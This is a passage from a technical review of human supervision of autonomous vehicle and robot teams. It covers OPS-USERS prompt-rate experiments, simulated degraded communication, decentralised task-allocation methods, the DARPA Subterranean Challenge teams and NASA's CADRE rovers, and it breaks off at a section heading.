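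Using one person as the baseline meant that differences in reaction time added little noise, because her reactions were fast and consistent. It also came close to simulating having no consent rule at all. But 27 trials by one person are not equivalent to trials by many people, because any peculiarity in how she identified targets or answered chat messages would affect every trial.

The comparison also confounds two differences, because the obedient operator never changed a schedule and never added a search task. Either difference could explain the extra targets. This matters for design, because if the search tasks produced most of the gain, a supervisor could have achieved it by marking areas on a map whenever she had an idea, with no prompts and no schedules to approve. A third condition, in which people could add search tasks but had to accept every schedule, would have separated the two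 effects with fairly little extra work.

The vehicles also never failed and could not be destroyed, and the planner could not represent a vehicle in doubtful health or one that carried out a task badly. The test therefore did not cover a sudden loss like drone B's in the farm survey. The experiment may understate what people contribute, because their judgement should be most valuable when a fault occurs that designers did not foresee. But it may also understate their workload, because faults take time to diagnose. A supervisor who is busy 44% of the time with vehicles that never fail might be much busier with real ones.

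Ten minutes is also too short for boredom or fatigue to have much effect. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) examines prolonged low workload with networked vehicles, which is probably closer to an ordinary shift.

### Letting people set the prompt rate

Many participants had ignored the fixed prompts, so Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial that let people set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 each did three 15-minute sessions, which began with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All had used the testbed before, sixteen in an earlier experiment and the rest in a practice period just before this one. About a third, including officer cadets, had military experience.

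People used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. They changed it most often when it started at 120 seconds (21 of 29 people, compared with 17 at 30 seconds and 16 at 45). On average they shortened the long interval and lengthened the two short ones, but they did not end up in the same place:

| Starting interval | Average interval during the session | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 65 s | 30 s |
| 45 s | 70 s | 45 s |
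| 120 s | 102 s | 93 s |

Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, in which the starting value influences what people consider a reasonable setting. Part of the effect is simply inertia. Excluding the ten sessions in which someone turned the prompts off leaves 77, and in 33 of those nobody touched the dial, so the average interval equals the starting value by definition. The starting value may well influence people who do choose a setting, but these figures don't separate that influence from inertia. The lesson for designers is similar either way, because many people will keep whatever default they get.

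The dial set only how often the software prompted people to replan, and they could still replan whenever they wanted. The average time between replans did not differ significantly between the three starting values, but it varied more from person to person after a 120-second start, when some people replanned rapidly and others rarely. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier conference paper on the dial by Maere, Clare and Cummings, emphasises instead that people favoured particular intervals wherever they started. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if people had their own preferred pace of replanning but did not always bother to set the dial to match it.

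When the dial started at 30 seconds, people found fewer targets and kept track of them for less of the time than in the other two kinds of session. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at either other setting. Clare and colleagues take these results as confirmation that prompting people too quickly, even at the start, lowers performance.

This is plausible, but other findings in the same paper complicate it. People replanned about equally often and were about equally busy whatever the starting value. If frequent prompts hurt performance by distracting people, those who lengthened the interval should have done better than those who left it short. Yet the average interval in a session did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Perhaps the first few minutes matter more than the rest. The scenarios may also explain the result. Each session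 used a different one, and Clare and colleagues describe them as similar in difficulty but do not say how they matched scenarios to starting values. If the 30-second start always came with the same scenario, a few well-hidden targets could have produced the difference.

The workload results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, short fixed intervals made people busier. With the dial, neither the time people were busy nor their own ratings of workload differed significantly between the three starting values. Clare and colleagues conclude that people used the dial to regulate their workload. People probably did so to some extent, since on average they slowed down fast prompts and sped up slow ones. But everyone in this experiment had both the dial and previous practice, so comparing it with the first experiment cannot separate the effect of the dial from that of practice. Performance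 did not improve overall with the dial.

There may be no single best rate of replanning. Maere and colleagues report that when the team replanned more, it destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. The best rate then depends on which task matters more, and that can change during a mission.

### Changing what the planner aims for

Clare tried to address the complaint that the planner had the wrong priorities by letting 30 people change its formula for scoring plans mid-mission. In one version they could select a single goal, such as finding new targets. In another they could select several goals, which the planner weighted equally. A third version kept the formula fixed.

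People rated their performance and confidence highest when they could select several goals. They also changed the formula less often than those with a single goal, had a better idea of what was going on, and had more spare attention. But their actual performance and workload did not differ significantly from those of people with the fixed formula. Supervisors can evidently feel more in control of a planner without getting better results from it, so their opinions alone are not enough to judge an interface.

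The single-goal version improved results on particular goals, including the search for new targets, but it also led to some violations of the rules of engagement, such as destroying a target without permission. In these missions, the command centre had to permit an attack before the supervisor approved the launch. The software's consent rule made the armed drone wait for her approval, but did not prevent her from giving it before the command centre had permitted the attack.

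## The same vehicle team with missing and delayed links

In his MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) used the OPS-USERS testbed to measure how much worse the team does when some links are missing or delayed. His networks were poor, but they never reached the worst case, in which the team splits into groups that cannot communicate with each other.

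### How a shared plan comes apart

Suppose four drones, numbered 1 to 4, have to search three areas, the north, east and south. Each search takes ten minutes, including flight. With working links, three drones take one area each, the fourth stays in reserve, and the team finishes in ten minutes.

Now suppose all four drones receive the task list, but a hill cuts drones 1 and 2 off from drones 3 and 4 before they can divide it up. As Southern explains, each group in a decentralised team goes on cooperating internally after a split, so vehicles in different groups may attempt the same task. In an auction such as CBBA, each pair receives no bids from the other and takes all three areas:

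| | Minutes 0–10 | Minutes 10–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | north | south |
| Drone 2 | east | – |
| Drone 3 | south | east |
| Drone 4 | north | – |

By minute 10, the team has searched every area and wasted only one search. But neither pair knows what the other has done, so drones 1 and 3 keep searching. By minute 20, the team has made six searches of three areas.

Two groups can also each leave a task to the other. Suppose the drones are still in contact when drone 2 wins the east. Drone 4, which is nearer, then outbids it, so drone 2 drops the task. Then the hill cuts the link. Drone 4 turns out to have too little battery for the trip and gives up the east, assuming drone 2 will take it back. Drone 3 is too far away to help. Drone 2 never receives the message that drone 4 has given up the task, so its records still show drone 4 as the winner. No drone searches the east, and neither pair's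 records show a problem.

Leaving an area unsearched is usually worse than searching it twice, because the gap can go unnoticed until the link returns. A designer can reduce this risk by making claims expire. If drone 2 treated the east as open again after ten minutes without news from drone 4, it would go there itself, but it would sometimes repeat a search that drone 4 had already finished. How long a claim should last depends on whether missing a task or repeating it would do more harm.

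When the link returns, the groups have to merge their records. Completed work is easy to merge, because a finished search counts no matter which group did it. If the first split ended at minute 10, the drones could cancel both remaining searches. For unfinished tasks, CBBA's rule that the highest bid wins works only if the bids are current, since a drone may have bid when it was close to an area and then flown away. Preferring the most recent claim avoids this, but it requires synchronized clocks, and the most recent claim may come from the group with less information.

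The supervisor's instructions need a separate rule. Suppose she can reach only drones 1 and 2 during the split, and she cancels the task in the south. Drones 3 and 4 keep reassigning tasks between themselves, so when the link returns, they have the newest plan, which still includes the south. If the team adopted that plan, it would bring back the task she cancelled. The approved task list should therefore have its own version number, which the vehicles cannot change. On reconnection, the team would adopt the list with the highest number and hold a new auction to assign its tasks. This works as long as only one person can approve lists. If two supervisors had each approved a new list for a different group, somebody would have to choose between them.

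### How old the supervisor's information is

If the supervisor gets a brief update every T minutes, her information is T minutes old just before the next one and T/2 minutes old on average. If each update also takes d minutes to arrive, the average becomes T/2 + d and the worst case T + d. With an update every 20 minutes and a delay of half a minute, her information is 10.5 minutes old on average and 20.5 at worst. In the farm survey, the two-minute contacts lower the average over the whole cycle to 8.1 minutes.

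Relays make this worse. If drone 4 can pass information only to drone 1, once every 20 minutes, and drone 1 contacts the supervisor every 20 minutes on an unrelated schedule, her information about drone 4 is 20 minutes old on average and up to 40. Her instructions can also be out of date, because if she can't decide during one contact, she sends her decision at the next, based on information from the first.

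The vehicles can carry out their plans even when they lose the ground station, which Cummings and colleagues count as an advantage of OPS-USERS. If they could adopt every slightly better plan that the software found, about one every ten seconds, they would make 120 revisions in a twenty-minute gap, and the supervisor's information would be 60 revisions behind on average. Southern describes churning, in which a planner that works from noisy data keeps switching between plans of nearly equal value. Many of the revisions might therefore cancel out, so their number is a poor guide to how much the plan has changed.

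### Replacing the operator with a model

Southern wanted to test 126 combinations of network, delay and prompt interval, with 30 ten-minute missions for each. The total of 3,780 missions was too many for human participants, so he replaced them with a model fitted to data from the first OPS-USERS experiment. For most jobs, the model waits for a random time before it acts. These waits are drawn from log-normal distributions fitted to the times people had taken, so many are short and a few are long.

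| Job | Average time | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a new target | 6.8 s | Always identifies it correctly |
| Approve a missile launch | 4.0 s | Always approves |
| Review a proposed plan | 5.2 s | Tries to change it 32% of the time, by adding the unassigned task closest to a vehicle |
| Act on a message that reclassifies targets | – | Acts correctly 70% of the time, or 40% when prompts come every 30 seconds |

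The data on reviewing plans come only from people who consistently followed the prompts. Southern also lists creating search tasks among the operator's jobs but does not explain how the model did this. The omission is significant because search tasks may have produced much of the benefit people brought to the earlier experiment.

To validate the model, Southern compared its performance with that of the human participants under perfect links, at the same three prompt intervals. He found no significant difference in area searched, targets found or hostile targets destroyed.

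This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Judging by the spread of Southern's later results, a test with about 30 missions on each side had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points in area searched. The effects he later reported for that measure were smaller. The human missions also included those of people who had ignored the prompts and performed worse. A model of those who followed the prompts should perhaps have beaten the group average, and a more sensitive test might have shown that it did. Southern also did not compare the model with people on how long the team kept track of targets, one of the two measures that later proved to depend most on the links.

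### Three networks and six delays

Each network connected five agents, the four vehicles and the ground station:

- In the fully connected network, every agent had a direct link to every other.
- In the groups network, the vehicles formed two pairs. Each vehicle had direct links to its partner and to the ground station, which relayed messages between the pairs.
- In the round-robin network, the agents formed a one-way ring. Each could send messages only to the next, so a message might have to pass through three others.

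Southern set the delay on every link to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. With a 10-second delay on each link, a message in the ring could take 40 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer always took 50 seconds in total.

A message could still get from any agent to any other, so the experiment did not test a split network. It is also unclear whether the experiment tested CBBA. Southern calls the planner Robust Decentralized Task Assignment, a related auction in which vehicles first reconcile their information, but Cummings and colleagues say OPS-USERS used CBBA. The software may have changed between the two accounts.

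These are the averages over all delays and prompt intervals:

| Measure | Fully connected | Groups | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| Targets found | 54.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Time on track | 92.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 28.1% | 27.3% | 19.5% |

Poor links had little effect on searching. Delay lowered both search measures by about 2 to 4 percentage points before the measures levelled off, and the choice of network made no significant difference. Vehicles with time to spare search without waiting for instructions, so they need to communicate mainly to avoid searching the same ground.

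Southern suggests another reason, which makes the result less reassuring. A team that finds more targets spends more time tracking them and has less time to search. If poor links keep vehicles from receiving tracking tasks, those vehicles may have more time to search, which could hide some of the damage from those links.

Tracking got steadily worse as delay increased, and it declined much faster in the ring. As delay rose from zero to ten seconds, time on track fell by about 4 points in the two better-connected networks and by about 15 in the ring. Delay had its largest effect on the destruction of hostile targets. Averaged over the three networks, the share destroyed was roughly 15 to 17 percentage points lower at ten seconds than with no delay, and the decline was again steepest in the ring.

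This is probably because these jobs depend on several messages in a row, some of them to and from the supervisor. In the ring, with a ten-second delay per link, news of a target can take 40 seconds to reach the ground station, and the approved task list can take another 40 to reach every vehicle. With the model's average times for identifying the target and reviewing the plan included, about a minute and a half of the ten-minute mission can pass before all the vehicles can bid. If a launch request travels the same way, the armed drone waits nearly another minute for approval after it arrives.

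If this is right, the consent rule accounts for much of the loss. The groups network supports this view. It lacked the direct links between the two pairs but kept every vehicle's link to the ground station, and it performed as well as the fully connected network. But the ring weakened both types of link, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Southern suggests that future tests keep the number of links constant and change which agents they connect.

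### Replanning more often did not help

Southern also tested whether the operator could make up for poor links by replanning more often. He set the prompts at intervals from 30 to 120 seconds, in steps of 15. With prompts every 30 seconds rather than every 120, time on track was about 3 points higher, but the team searched 6 points less of the area and found 4 points fewer targets. The number of hostile targets destroyed showed no clear trend.

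If frequent replanning compensated for poor links, it should have helped more as the links got worse. Southern found no significant interaction of this kind with either the network or the delay, and with 3,780 missions, that is fairly convincing for the model he used. However, he had programmed the model to miss more messages at the shortest interval, 30 seconds, as people had done, which put that interval at a disadvantage.

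Southern's experiment cannsupport his conclusion that OPS-USERS isolates operators from the effects of communication failures, because the simulated operator had no way of reacting to a failure. It took the same time over each job whether its information was current or 40 seconds old. A person who saw a vehicle seem to ignore an instruction might send the instruction again, wait, or stop trusting the display. Southern acknowledges that the model would miss such changes in behaviour and recommends repeating the most extreme conditions with human participants.

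The model also included no misidentified targets or refused launches. The results therefore show how much time the consent rule adds over slow links, but not whether people who approve launches using old information still catch mistakes.

### Newer work on dividing tasks over poor links

Other methods of dividing tasks work better than CBBA when messages get lost. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six of them in simulation. One was ACBBA, a version of CBBA for robots that do not all exchange messages at the same time. In the main tests, four robots had to visit ten known targets on a grid.

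In one test, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a plan. Lott and Honary counted a plan as stable if it assigned every target exactly once and stayed the same for a set number of rounds. With perfect links, ACBBA produced a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, it did so in only 9. In this benchmark, ACBBA robots send only the changes to their records, so a lost message can leave two robots in disagreement until something else changes. Resending the full records periodically might improve the result, but it would add traffic.

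Two other methods produced a stable plan in all 100 trials at both settings. In HIPC (Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus), each robot predicts what the others will do and uses messages to correct conflicts. In DMCHBA, a matching method, each robot calculates the assignment for the whole team and carries out its own share, without sending messages about who does what. The test strongly favoured DMCHBA because every robot started with the same complete information and so was bound to calculate the same assignment.

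The differences were smaller once the robots moved and had to report their positions over the poor links. A robot that had not received word that another had reached a target would go there too. With the methods set to keep the longest route short, DMCHBA averaged 1.7 unnecessary visits per mission and HIPC 1.4. The longest route averaged 26.9 steps with ACBBA, 25.1 with HIPC and 24.8 with DMCHBA. When HIPC was set to minimise total distance instead, the whole team travelled 67 steps, compared with 96 with ACBBA.

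These results show an improvement for links that lose messages, which is a milder problem than a split. In the tests with random loss, at least 30% of messages still got through. In the tests with bursts of loss, the bursts averaged ten messages at 50% loss. The robots' collision warnings were also exempt from loss, but warnings between drones on opposite sides of a hill could be lost.

Another approach is to send fewer messages. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies CBBA's traffic as a potential bottleneck where bandwidth is limited. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) cut the number of messages by up to 52% in simulation and showed theoretically that the solutions remain as good as CBBA's. This helps when a channel is crowded, but not when two groups have no link at all.

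When a team actually splits, some researchers have each group predict what the others will do. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), robots form a chain of relays from a base to a distant goal. If the chain breaks, each group plans its own moves together with those it expects from the other groups, so that they can rebuild the chain. *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026) treats intermittent links as normal and aims to keep the division of areas among drones consistent without messages about which drone takes which area. Prediction works only as far as the groups know the same facts. In the earlier example, drone 2 would have had to guess that drone 4's battery was low.

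Robots can also plan when to meet. In *Spatio-Temporal Reconnection for Multi-Robot Networks using Adaptive Prescribed-Time CBFs* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), robots may lose contact for a while. The method balances the work in progress against the urgency of reconnecting, then brings the robots back into contact within a set time. In *CoCoPlan* (2026), the team plans its tasks and meetings together. At each meeting, the robots wait until everyone is in position before they replan, which keeps their plans consistent but means that one late robot holds up the rest. *MoRoCo* (2025) avoids gathering the whole team by passing plan changes through meetings between pairs of robots. When a robot leaves the circuit of meetings, the change takes two consecutive meetings, so that the next robot learns of the new plan first.

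Regular meetings would also limit how out of date a supervisor's information could get, if one of the robots reported to her on a schedule. A consent rule would still add delay, because a request would have to wait for the next report. Work on human supervision has not fully adopted these methods. *HECTOR* (2026), a framework for supervising robot fleets, still needs a connected network for robots to coordinate, and leaves more realistic models of intermittent communication to ongoing work.

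## One supervisor and a robot team underground: the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

Southern's simulated links were slow, but every message could get through. Underground, robots can lose contact altogether. From 2019 to 2021, DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent real robots into unknown tunnels, caves and urban underground spaces to look for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and simulated survivors. In the final, only one person per team could interact with the robots during the mission.

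### The competition

DARPA held separate events for tunnels in August 2019 and urban spaces in February 2020. The final, in September 2021, combined all three settings in one course in Louisville, Kentucky. In the prize run, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects and could submit at most 40 reports. A report scored a point if it gave the right type of object and a location within five metres of its true position.

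The supervisor worked at a base station outside the course. Four teammates could prepare the robots at the entrance but could not see the robots' data or send commands. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021), which describes Team CoSTAR's system, explains that the supervisor typically had contact only with robots near the entrance. Robots that went deeper had to bring their findings back, leave radio relays behind them, or pass their data to a returning robot.

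Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, list the final scores:

| Team | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

CERBERUS won despite the tie. MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, used four robots so that its supervisor could follow every robot's data and deal with problems. CoSTAR, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, usually planned for four to six. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) reports that CoSTAR's supervisor could have handled more than six, but that more robots might have overloaded the radio network when they came back with stored data. Fan-out formulas leave out this network limit.

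### How MARBLE's robots chose where to go

MARBLE had two four-legged Spots and two wheeled Huskies that could each carry six radio relays. Every robot planned its own route and could change it without approval.

A robot first considers a path that continues roughly in its current direction. If the path leads to enough unseen space and stays far enough from where its teammates have been, the robot takes it without looking for a better one. Otherwise it checks other paths nearby, then paths to more distant edges of its map. If none meets both conditions, it accepts one that leads to enough unseen space, even if teammates have been near it. If there is no such path, it heads for the place farthest from its teammates' past positions.

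This suits intermittent links because a record of where a teammate has been stays accurate however long the link is down, whereas a bid in an auction goes out of date. A robot that has missed the latest positions may explore a place a teammate has already covered, but it is unlikely to leave a place unexplored because its plan relies on a teammate going there.

The robot also has to decide when to stop exploring and report, which it does by adding up the weights for each option. Suppose, for illustration, that exploring has a weight of 5, restoring contact 2 and reporting finds 6. When the robot is out of contact and has nothing to report, exploring scores 5 and going home scores 2, so it explores. Once it has three unreported objects, or five minutes after it found the first, the weight for reporting also counts. Going home then scores 8, so the robot turns back. When it regains contact,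 that score drops to 6, which is still higher than the 5 for exploring, so the robot stays in contact until it has delivered its reports.

A command from the supervisor adds its own weight to the same sum, so it overrides the robot's choice only if the robot's designers made that weight large enough.

The five-minute rule only loosely limits how old a report can get. If a robot finds one object and keeps moving away from the network for five minutes, it needs at least another five to return, so the report is at least ten minutes old when it arrives. A robot that finds nothing has no reports to bring back, and while it is silent the supervisor may be unable to tell whether it is still working or has broken down.

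### What the robots sent when a link returned

Each MARBLE robot broadcast a message every second without waiting for confirmation. The message contained the robot's latest position and goal and a complete list of the objects it had found. The robot also passed on the same information from teammates it had heard from, so it could report for a robot that was out of contact with the supervisor.

The list was always complete, so a single message brought the receiver up to date. This avoids the weakness of ACBBA in Lott and Honary's benchmark, where robots sent only changes. Maps and photographs would take too much bandwidth to send repeatedly, so the robots sent them separately and checked that they had arrived. Reports of objects had priority over maps. In the final, a report also counted as undelivered until its photograph arrived, so a robot would stay in contact until the supervisor had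 the evidence to judge the report.

At the tunnel event, CoSTAR's robots stored all their data while out of range and then flooded the network when they reconnected. The team then switched to software that could prioritize important data and keep traffic within a set limit.

### What MARBLE's supervisor saw and approved

The supervisor's screen showed a merged map with the position of each robot in contact, what it was doing, and its next goal and path. Object reports appeared with a photograph, a position and a confidence score. New reports flashed, and duplicates of another robot's report turned grey. The supervisor could give a robot a destination, order it to drop a relay or go home, or drive it with a game controller.

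During the final event, the team noticed it had spare bandwidth and added live pictures from the Spots, at one frame per second. Five of MARBLE's 18 points came from objects that the supervisor saw in these pictures but the robots' detection software had missed.

The consent rule covered reports to DARPA, which only the supervisor could submit. The detection software sent 21 reports of visible objects. Ten were false, and the supervisor filtered out nearly all of the false ones. This is better evidence for human approval than the OPS-USERS experiments, which did not show how often approval caught a mistake. Judging a report was also easier than approving a plan, because each report came with a photograph that a person could check in seconds.

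### The five interventions

The supervisor drove each robot into the course by hand, which took between 35 and 75 seconds per robot. After that, the supervisor took over a robot five times:

1. **A narrow cave passage (minutes 3 to 7).** The first Spot would not enter because its planner assumed a cautious robot size. The supervisor drove it through for four minutes and saw a rope on the way, which scored a point. The passage led to a small cavern where the Spot photographed a helmet. The supervisor found the helmet in the stored pictures 49 minutes later, for a second point.
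2. **Fog in the tunnel (minutes 22 to 32).** The second Spot had a reasonable plan to explore part of the urban section. The supervisor wanted it in the tunnel instead, where fog blocked its planner, and drove it for almost ten minutes. It then explored the tunnel by itself. This intervention led to six points, a third of the team's total.
3. **A Husky near the exit (minute 35).** The supervisor spent 24 seconds steering it back into the course. This was only a precaution, since the planner already treated the area outside as explored.
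4. **Stairs by the subway platform (minutes 39 to 43).** The first Spot could not plan a way down because its laser scanner did not see far enough below it. It could also walk down stairs safely only backwards. The supervisor tried to drive it for 200 seconds and failed because the link was intermittent. The Spot went on working and later found a mobile phone along the platform.
5. **The other Husky near the exit (minute 50).** The supervisor steered it back in 21 seconds, again as a precaution.

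The attempt on the stairs failed because steering a robot remotely needs a continuous link. A robot can carry out an instruction such as "explore the tunnel" after the link drops, but a person steering it downstairs has to see the result of each movement before choosing the next. A simpler instruction would not have worked here either, because the robot couldn't plan the descent itself, so it needed the supervisor's help where the link was too unreliable for steering.

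Biggie and colleagues describe the robots as highly autonomous, and the five interventions did take up only about a tenth of the robots' combined working time. But they took 18 minutes of the supervisor's hour. Including launches, the supervisor spent about 35% of the mission driving robots, not counting time spent reading reports and watching the map. The number of interventions is a poor measure of workload if one of them lasts ten minutes.

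The first two interventions led to eight of the 18 points, but that probably overstates their value. The second Spot would otherwise have explored somewhere else during those ten minutes, and the supervisor would have had more time for reports. Still, sending a robot through fog to reach the unexplored tunnel behind it is the kind of strategic judgement a supervisor should make.

### Finds that the supervisor missed

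The robots passed near 25 of the 40 objects. Six of those 25 were not reported to DARPA, and the information about three of the six had already reached the supervisor's computer.

About 20 minutes into the mission, the supervisor noticed that the second Spot had lost track of its position and was returning home, and turned to the other robots. The Spot then stopped for 33 seconds in front of a ventilation outlet and sent pictures of it, which nobody looked at. Nobody looked at pictures of a helmet either. The supervisor also missed a proper report of another vent, which included a photograph and a position accurate to 1.24 metres and arrived about seven minutes before the end. Biggie and colleagues blame the workload and poor notification design.

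Unnoticed problems were also the main cause of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator. MARBLE's robots kept exploring instead of waiting, which made the delay harder to see. Three more points would not have changed the team's rank, but in a real rescue, a missed report could mean that a person is not found.

### CoSTAR's watchdog

Each CoSTAR robot followed a mission file, a flow chart of behaviours such as exploring, dropping a relay or returning to base. A program called the executive stepped through this file. A separate mechanism, the mission watchdog, monitored the mission's progress and the communication links to make sure that a robot could send back its data whatever state the executive was in.

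This is similar to Foster's advice to enforce important limits outside the agent. If the program that decides when to report gets stuck, the supervisor needs another way to get the robot's data.

A different rule applied when a robot lost contact. At a trial in April 2019, a Husky lost its link soon after turning into a side passage and, as designed, returned to base along the route it had recorded. Returning at once is safe but limits exploration to places with a signal. At the tunnel event four months later, another Husky drove 1.26 kilometres, with long periods out of contact, and came back into range at the end of the mission.

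### Copilot, an assistant for the supervisor

At first, CoSTAR's supervisors were so busy remembering tasks that they had little attention left for strategy. At the urban event, a teammate with paper checklists told the supervisor what to do next. For the final, DARPA allowed only five people in the preparation area, including the supervisor, down from ten, so the team wanted software to take over that teammate's role.

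The resulting program, Copilot, treats the supervisor as a member of the robot team and schedules tasks for the whole team. The first version mainly kept a list of tasks, so people no longer had to remember each one, but they still had to start most of them, do parts by hand and confirm the result. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that it had shifted work instead of reducing it, and the problem got worse with every robot they added.

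The improved version of Copilot carries out most routine tasks itself. Each task has an expected duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come first. Setting up and launching four robots takes about 60 tasks. Copilot checks that the conditions for a task hold, runs it and checks the result. If the task fails, Copilot retries it several times, allowing more time, before reporting the failure to the supervisor, who can investigate or order another attempt. Some steps still need a person, and a robot may enter the course only after the supervisor makes a go/no-go decision.

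Copilot recalculates the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and sooner if a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy. If no schedule meets all the deadlines, it relaxes some of them, for instance by letting preparation run into the exploration time, and alerts the supervisor in critical cases. In OPS-USERS, prompts to decide on a new plan were too frequent for many people when they came every 30 seconds. Copilot can replan far more often because it usually does so without prompting the supervisor for a decision.

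In one preliminary run of the final event, CoSTAR sent in six robots in five and a half minutes. At the urban event, each robot had taken longer than that on average, so launching four would have used at least 22 minutes of the hour. The improvement is large, but Copilot arrived together with a new interface and another year of practice. MARBLE's supervisor drove each robot in by hand after extensive practice, and those launches also took about a minute each, although longer gaps between them meant that the fourth robot entered only at minute 11. Practice may therefore explain much of CoSTAR's gain too.

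The new interface was also meant to cut the time needed to check a reported object from about 90 seconds to 15. The team used the time saved to show the supervisor nearly six times as many uncertain reports, which kept the total checking time about the same. The team should find more objects this way, but the supervisor is as busy as before. Kaufmann and colleagues left a structured assessment of workload to future work, so their claim that the system lowered workload rests mostly on faster launches and less switching between programs.

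In the prize run, the supervisor had to go back to an older program to see the robots' maps of perceived risk, which the new interface left out. These maps help explain why a robot avoids a route, so the supervisor needed them most when something unexpected happened.

### What CoSTAR changed for larger sites

*An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu et al., 2025) describes what the team added after the urban event, where it had identified autonomous recovery from faults as a weakness. A robot compares its commanded speed with its measured speed. If the two differ too much for too long, it classifies itself as stuck, resets its planner, and then tries a set of movements such as wiggling free. A fallen Spot tries several times to sit up before it stands and resumes exploring. The robot notifies the supervisor and waits only if these attempts fail.

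MARBLE's second Spot slipped on a rock at minute 39 and had no such routine, so it was out of action for the rest of the mission. Recovery routines are especially valuable when a robot is out of contact, because its request for help may reach nobody.

The later system also changed when robots report. When a robot has stored too much unsent data, it stops exploring and goes to a place where the shared map shows a strong signal. It leaves once less than 200 kilobytes remain unsent. If the backlog has not shrunk after 60 seconds, perhaps because the network is congested, the robot moves to a place with a strong signal closer to the base. Unlike MARBLE's five-minute rule, this limits how much data the supervisor is missing, but it limits the age of a particular find less strictly.

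According to the 2025 account, software bugs, worn sensors and unforeseen conditions can cause major failures even after extensive testing. The final gave some support for this, because CoSTAR had to send in two extra robots during the prize run to make up for failures.

### How much the scores say about supervision

CERBERUS gave its supervisor a more active part in dividing up the work than MARBLE did. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the supervisor assigned tasks to each robot as part of one collective exploration strategy. One display showed the overall map and what every robot was doing, and the supervisor requested camera pictures or sensor data from a particular robot when needed. The supervisor usually told a robot to explore a certain area or to start exploring from a certain edge of the map, and sent it to an exact point only as a last resort.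 At the tunnel event, the supervisor had still told each robot where to go and how to get there.

One prize run per team is too little to rank methods of supervision. CERBERUS's five-point win over MARBLE does not show that central direction works better, because a single intervention earned MARBLE six points and the teams also differed in their robots, sensors and detection software. CoSTAR came first at the urban event and fifth in the final, even though it launched its robots much faster.

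The supervisors were also experts. MARBLE held thirteen full-scale rehearsals in the ten weeks before the final, while participants in the first OPS-USERS experiment trained for about half an hour. Someone who had not helped develop the robots might have been slower to see that one of them could get through the fog. To measure what the supervisor contributed, a team would have to repeat the same course with different supervisors, or with nobody intervening. CoSTAR came closest to such a test in a California lava tube, where a Spot explored everything it could reach in four runs and the operator only started the mission, but those runs used one robot at a time.

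The runs show that one well-prepared person can keep four robots doing useful work for an hour in a difficult place, even when some of them break down. That goes beyond the simulations, in which vehicles never failed. The runs tested lost contact less severely than MARBLE had expected, because its robots stayed connected in most of the areas they explored.

### Records of the mission

MARBLE recorded and published each robot's sensor data and outputs. The robots synchronized their clocks with the base station only at the start, because later corrections disturbed their position estimates. The clocks drifted by only a few milliseconds in an hour, so the order of events on different robots is fairly easy to reconstruct. With these records and DARPA's list of true positions, Biggie and colleagues could trace what happened to each object a robot had passed.

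Kaufmann and colleagues also analysed screen recordings, logs and mouse positions from CoSTAR's supervisor, using the mouse position as a rough guide to where the person was looking. Similar records from MARBLE's base station might have shown whether the missed vent report was hidden behind another window or visible while the supervisor was working on something else.

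## Lunar rovers that plan among themselves: NASA's CADRE

People have a smaller role in CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) than in the Subterranean Challenge, where a supervisor could drive a robot by hand when its planner would not route it into a passage. In CADRE, a NASA mission, three small rovers and a base station are to map a patch of the Moon. Controllers on Earth choose the patch, but "no human will approve each turn", Kanjumba (2026) writes in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*. The machines divide up the patch, plan their drives and change those plans within limits that engineers set beforehand.

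CADRE has not flown yet, so there are no results from the Moon, only a design and tests on Earth. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), dated 14 November, reports that NASA's schedule has the lander carrying CADRE, IM-3, launching in early 2027. Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives Intuitive Machines' own target as March or April. The original target was late 2023, according to *Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE)*, an old project page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

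### Two experiments

JPL's *CADRE* describes four-wheeled, solar-powered rovers the size of a carry-on bag, each with stereo cameras and a ground-penetrating radar. A base station on the lander relays messages to and from Earth. The rovers are meant to work through the daylight portion of one lunar day, about 14 Earth days.

In the first experiment, the rovers explore a region and classify all the ground they can reach as passable or blocked. In the second, they drive in formation so that their radars can jointly map what lies below the surface. The distance between rovers determines how deep the radars can measure, so the rovers have to keep that distance even when they drive around rocks.

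### How the team chooses a leader

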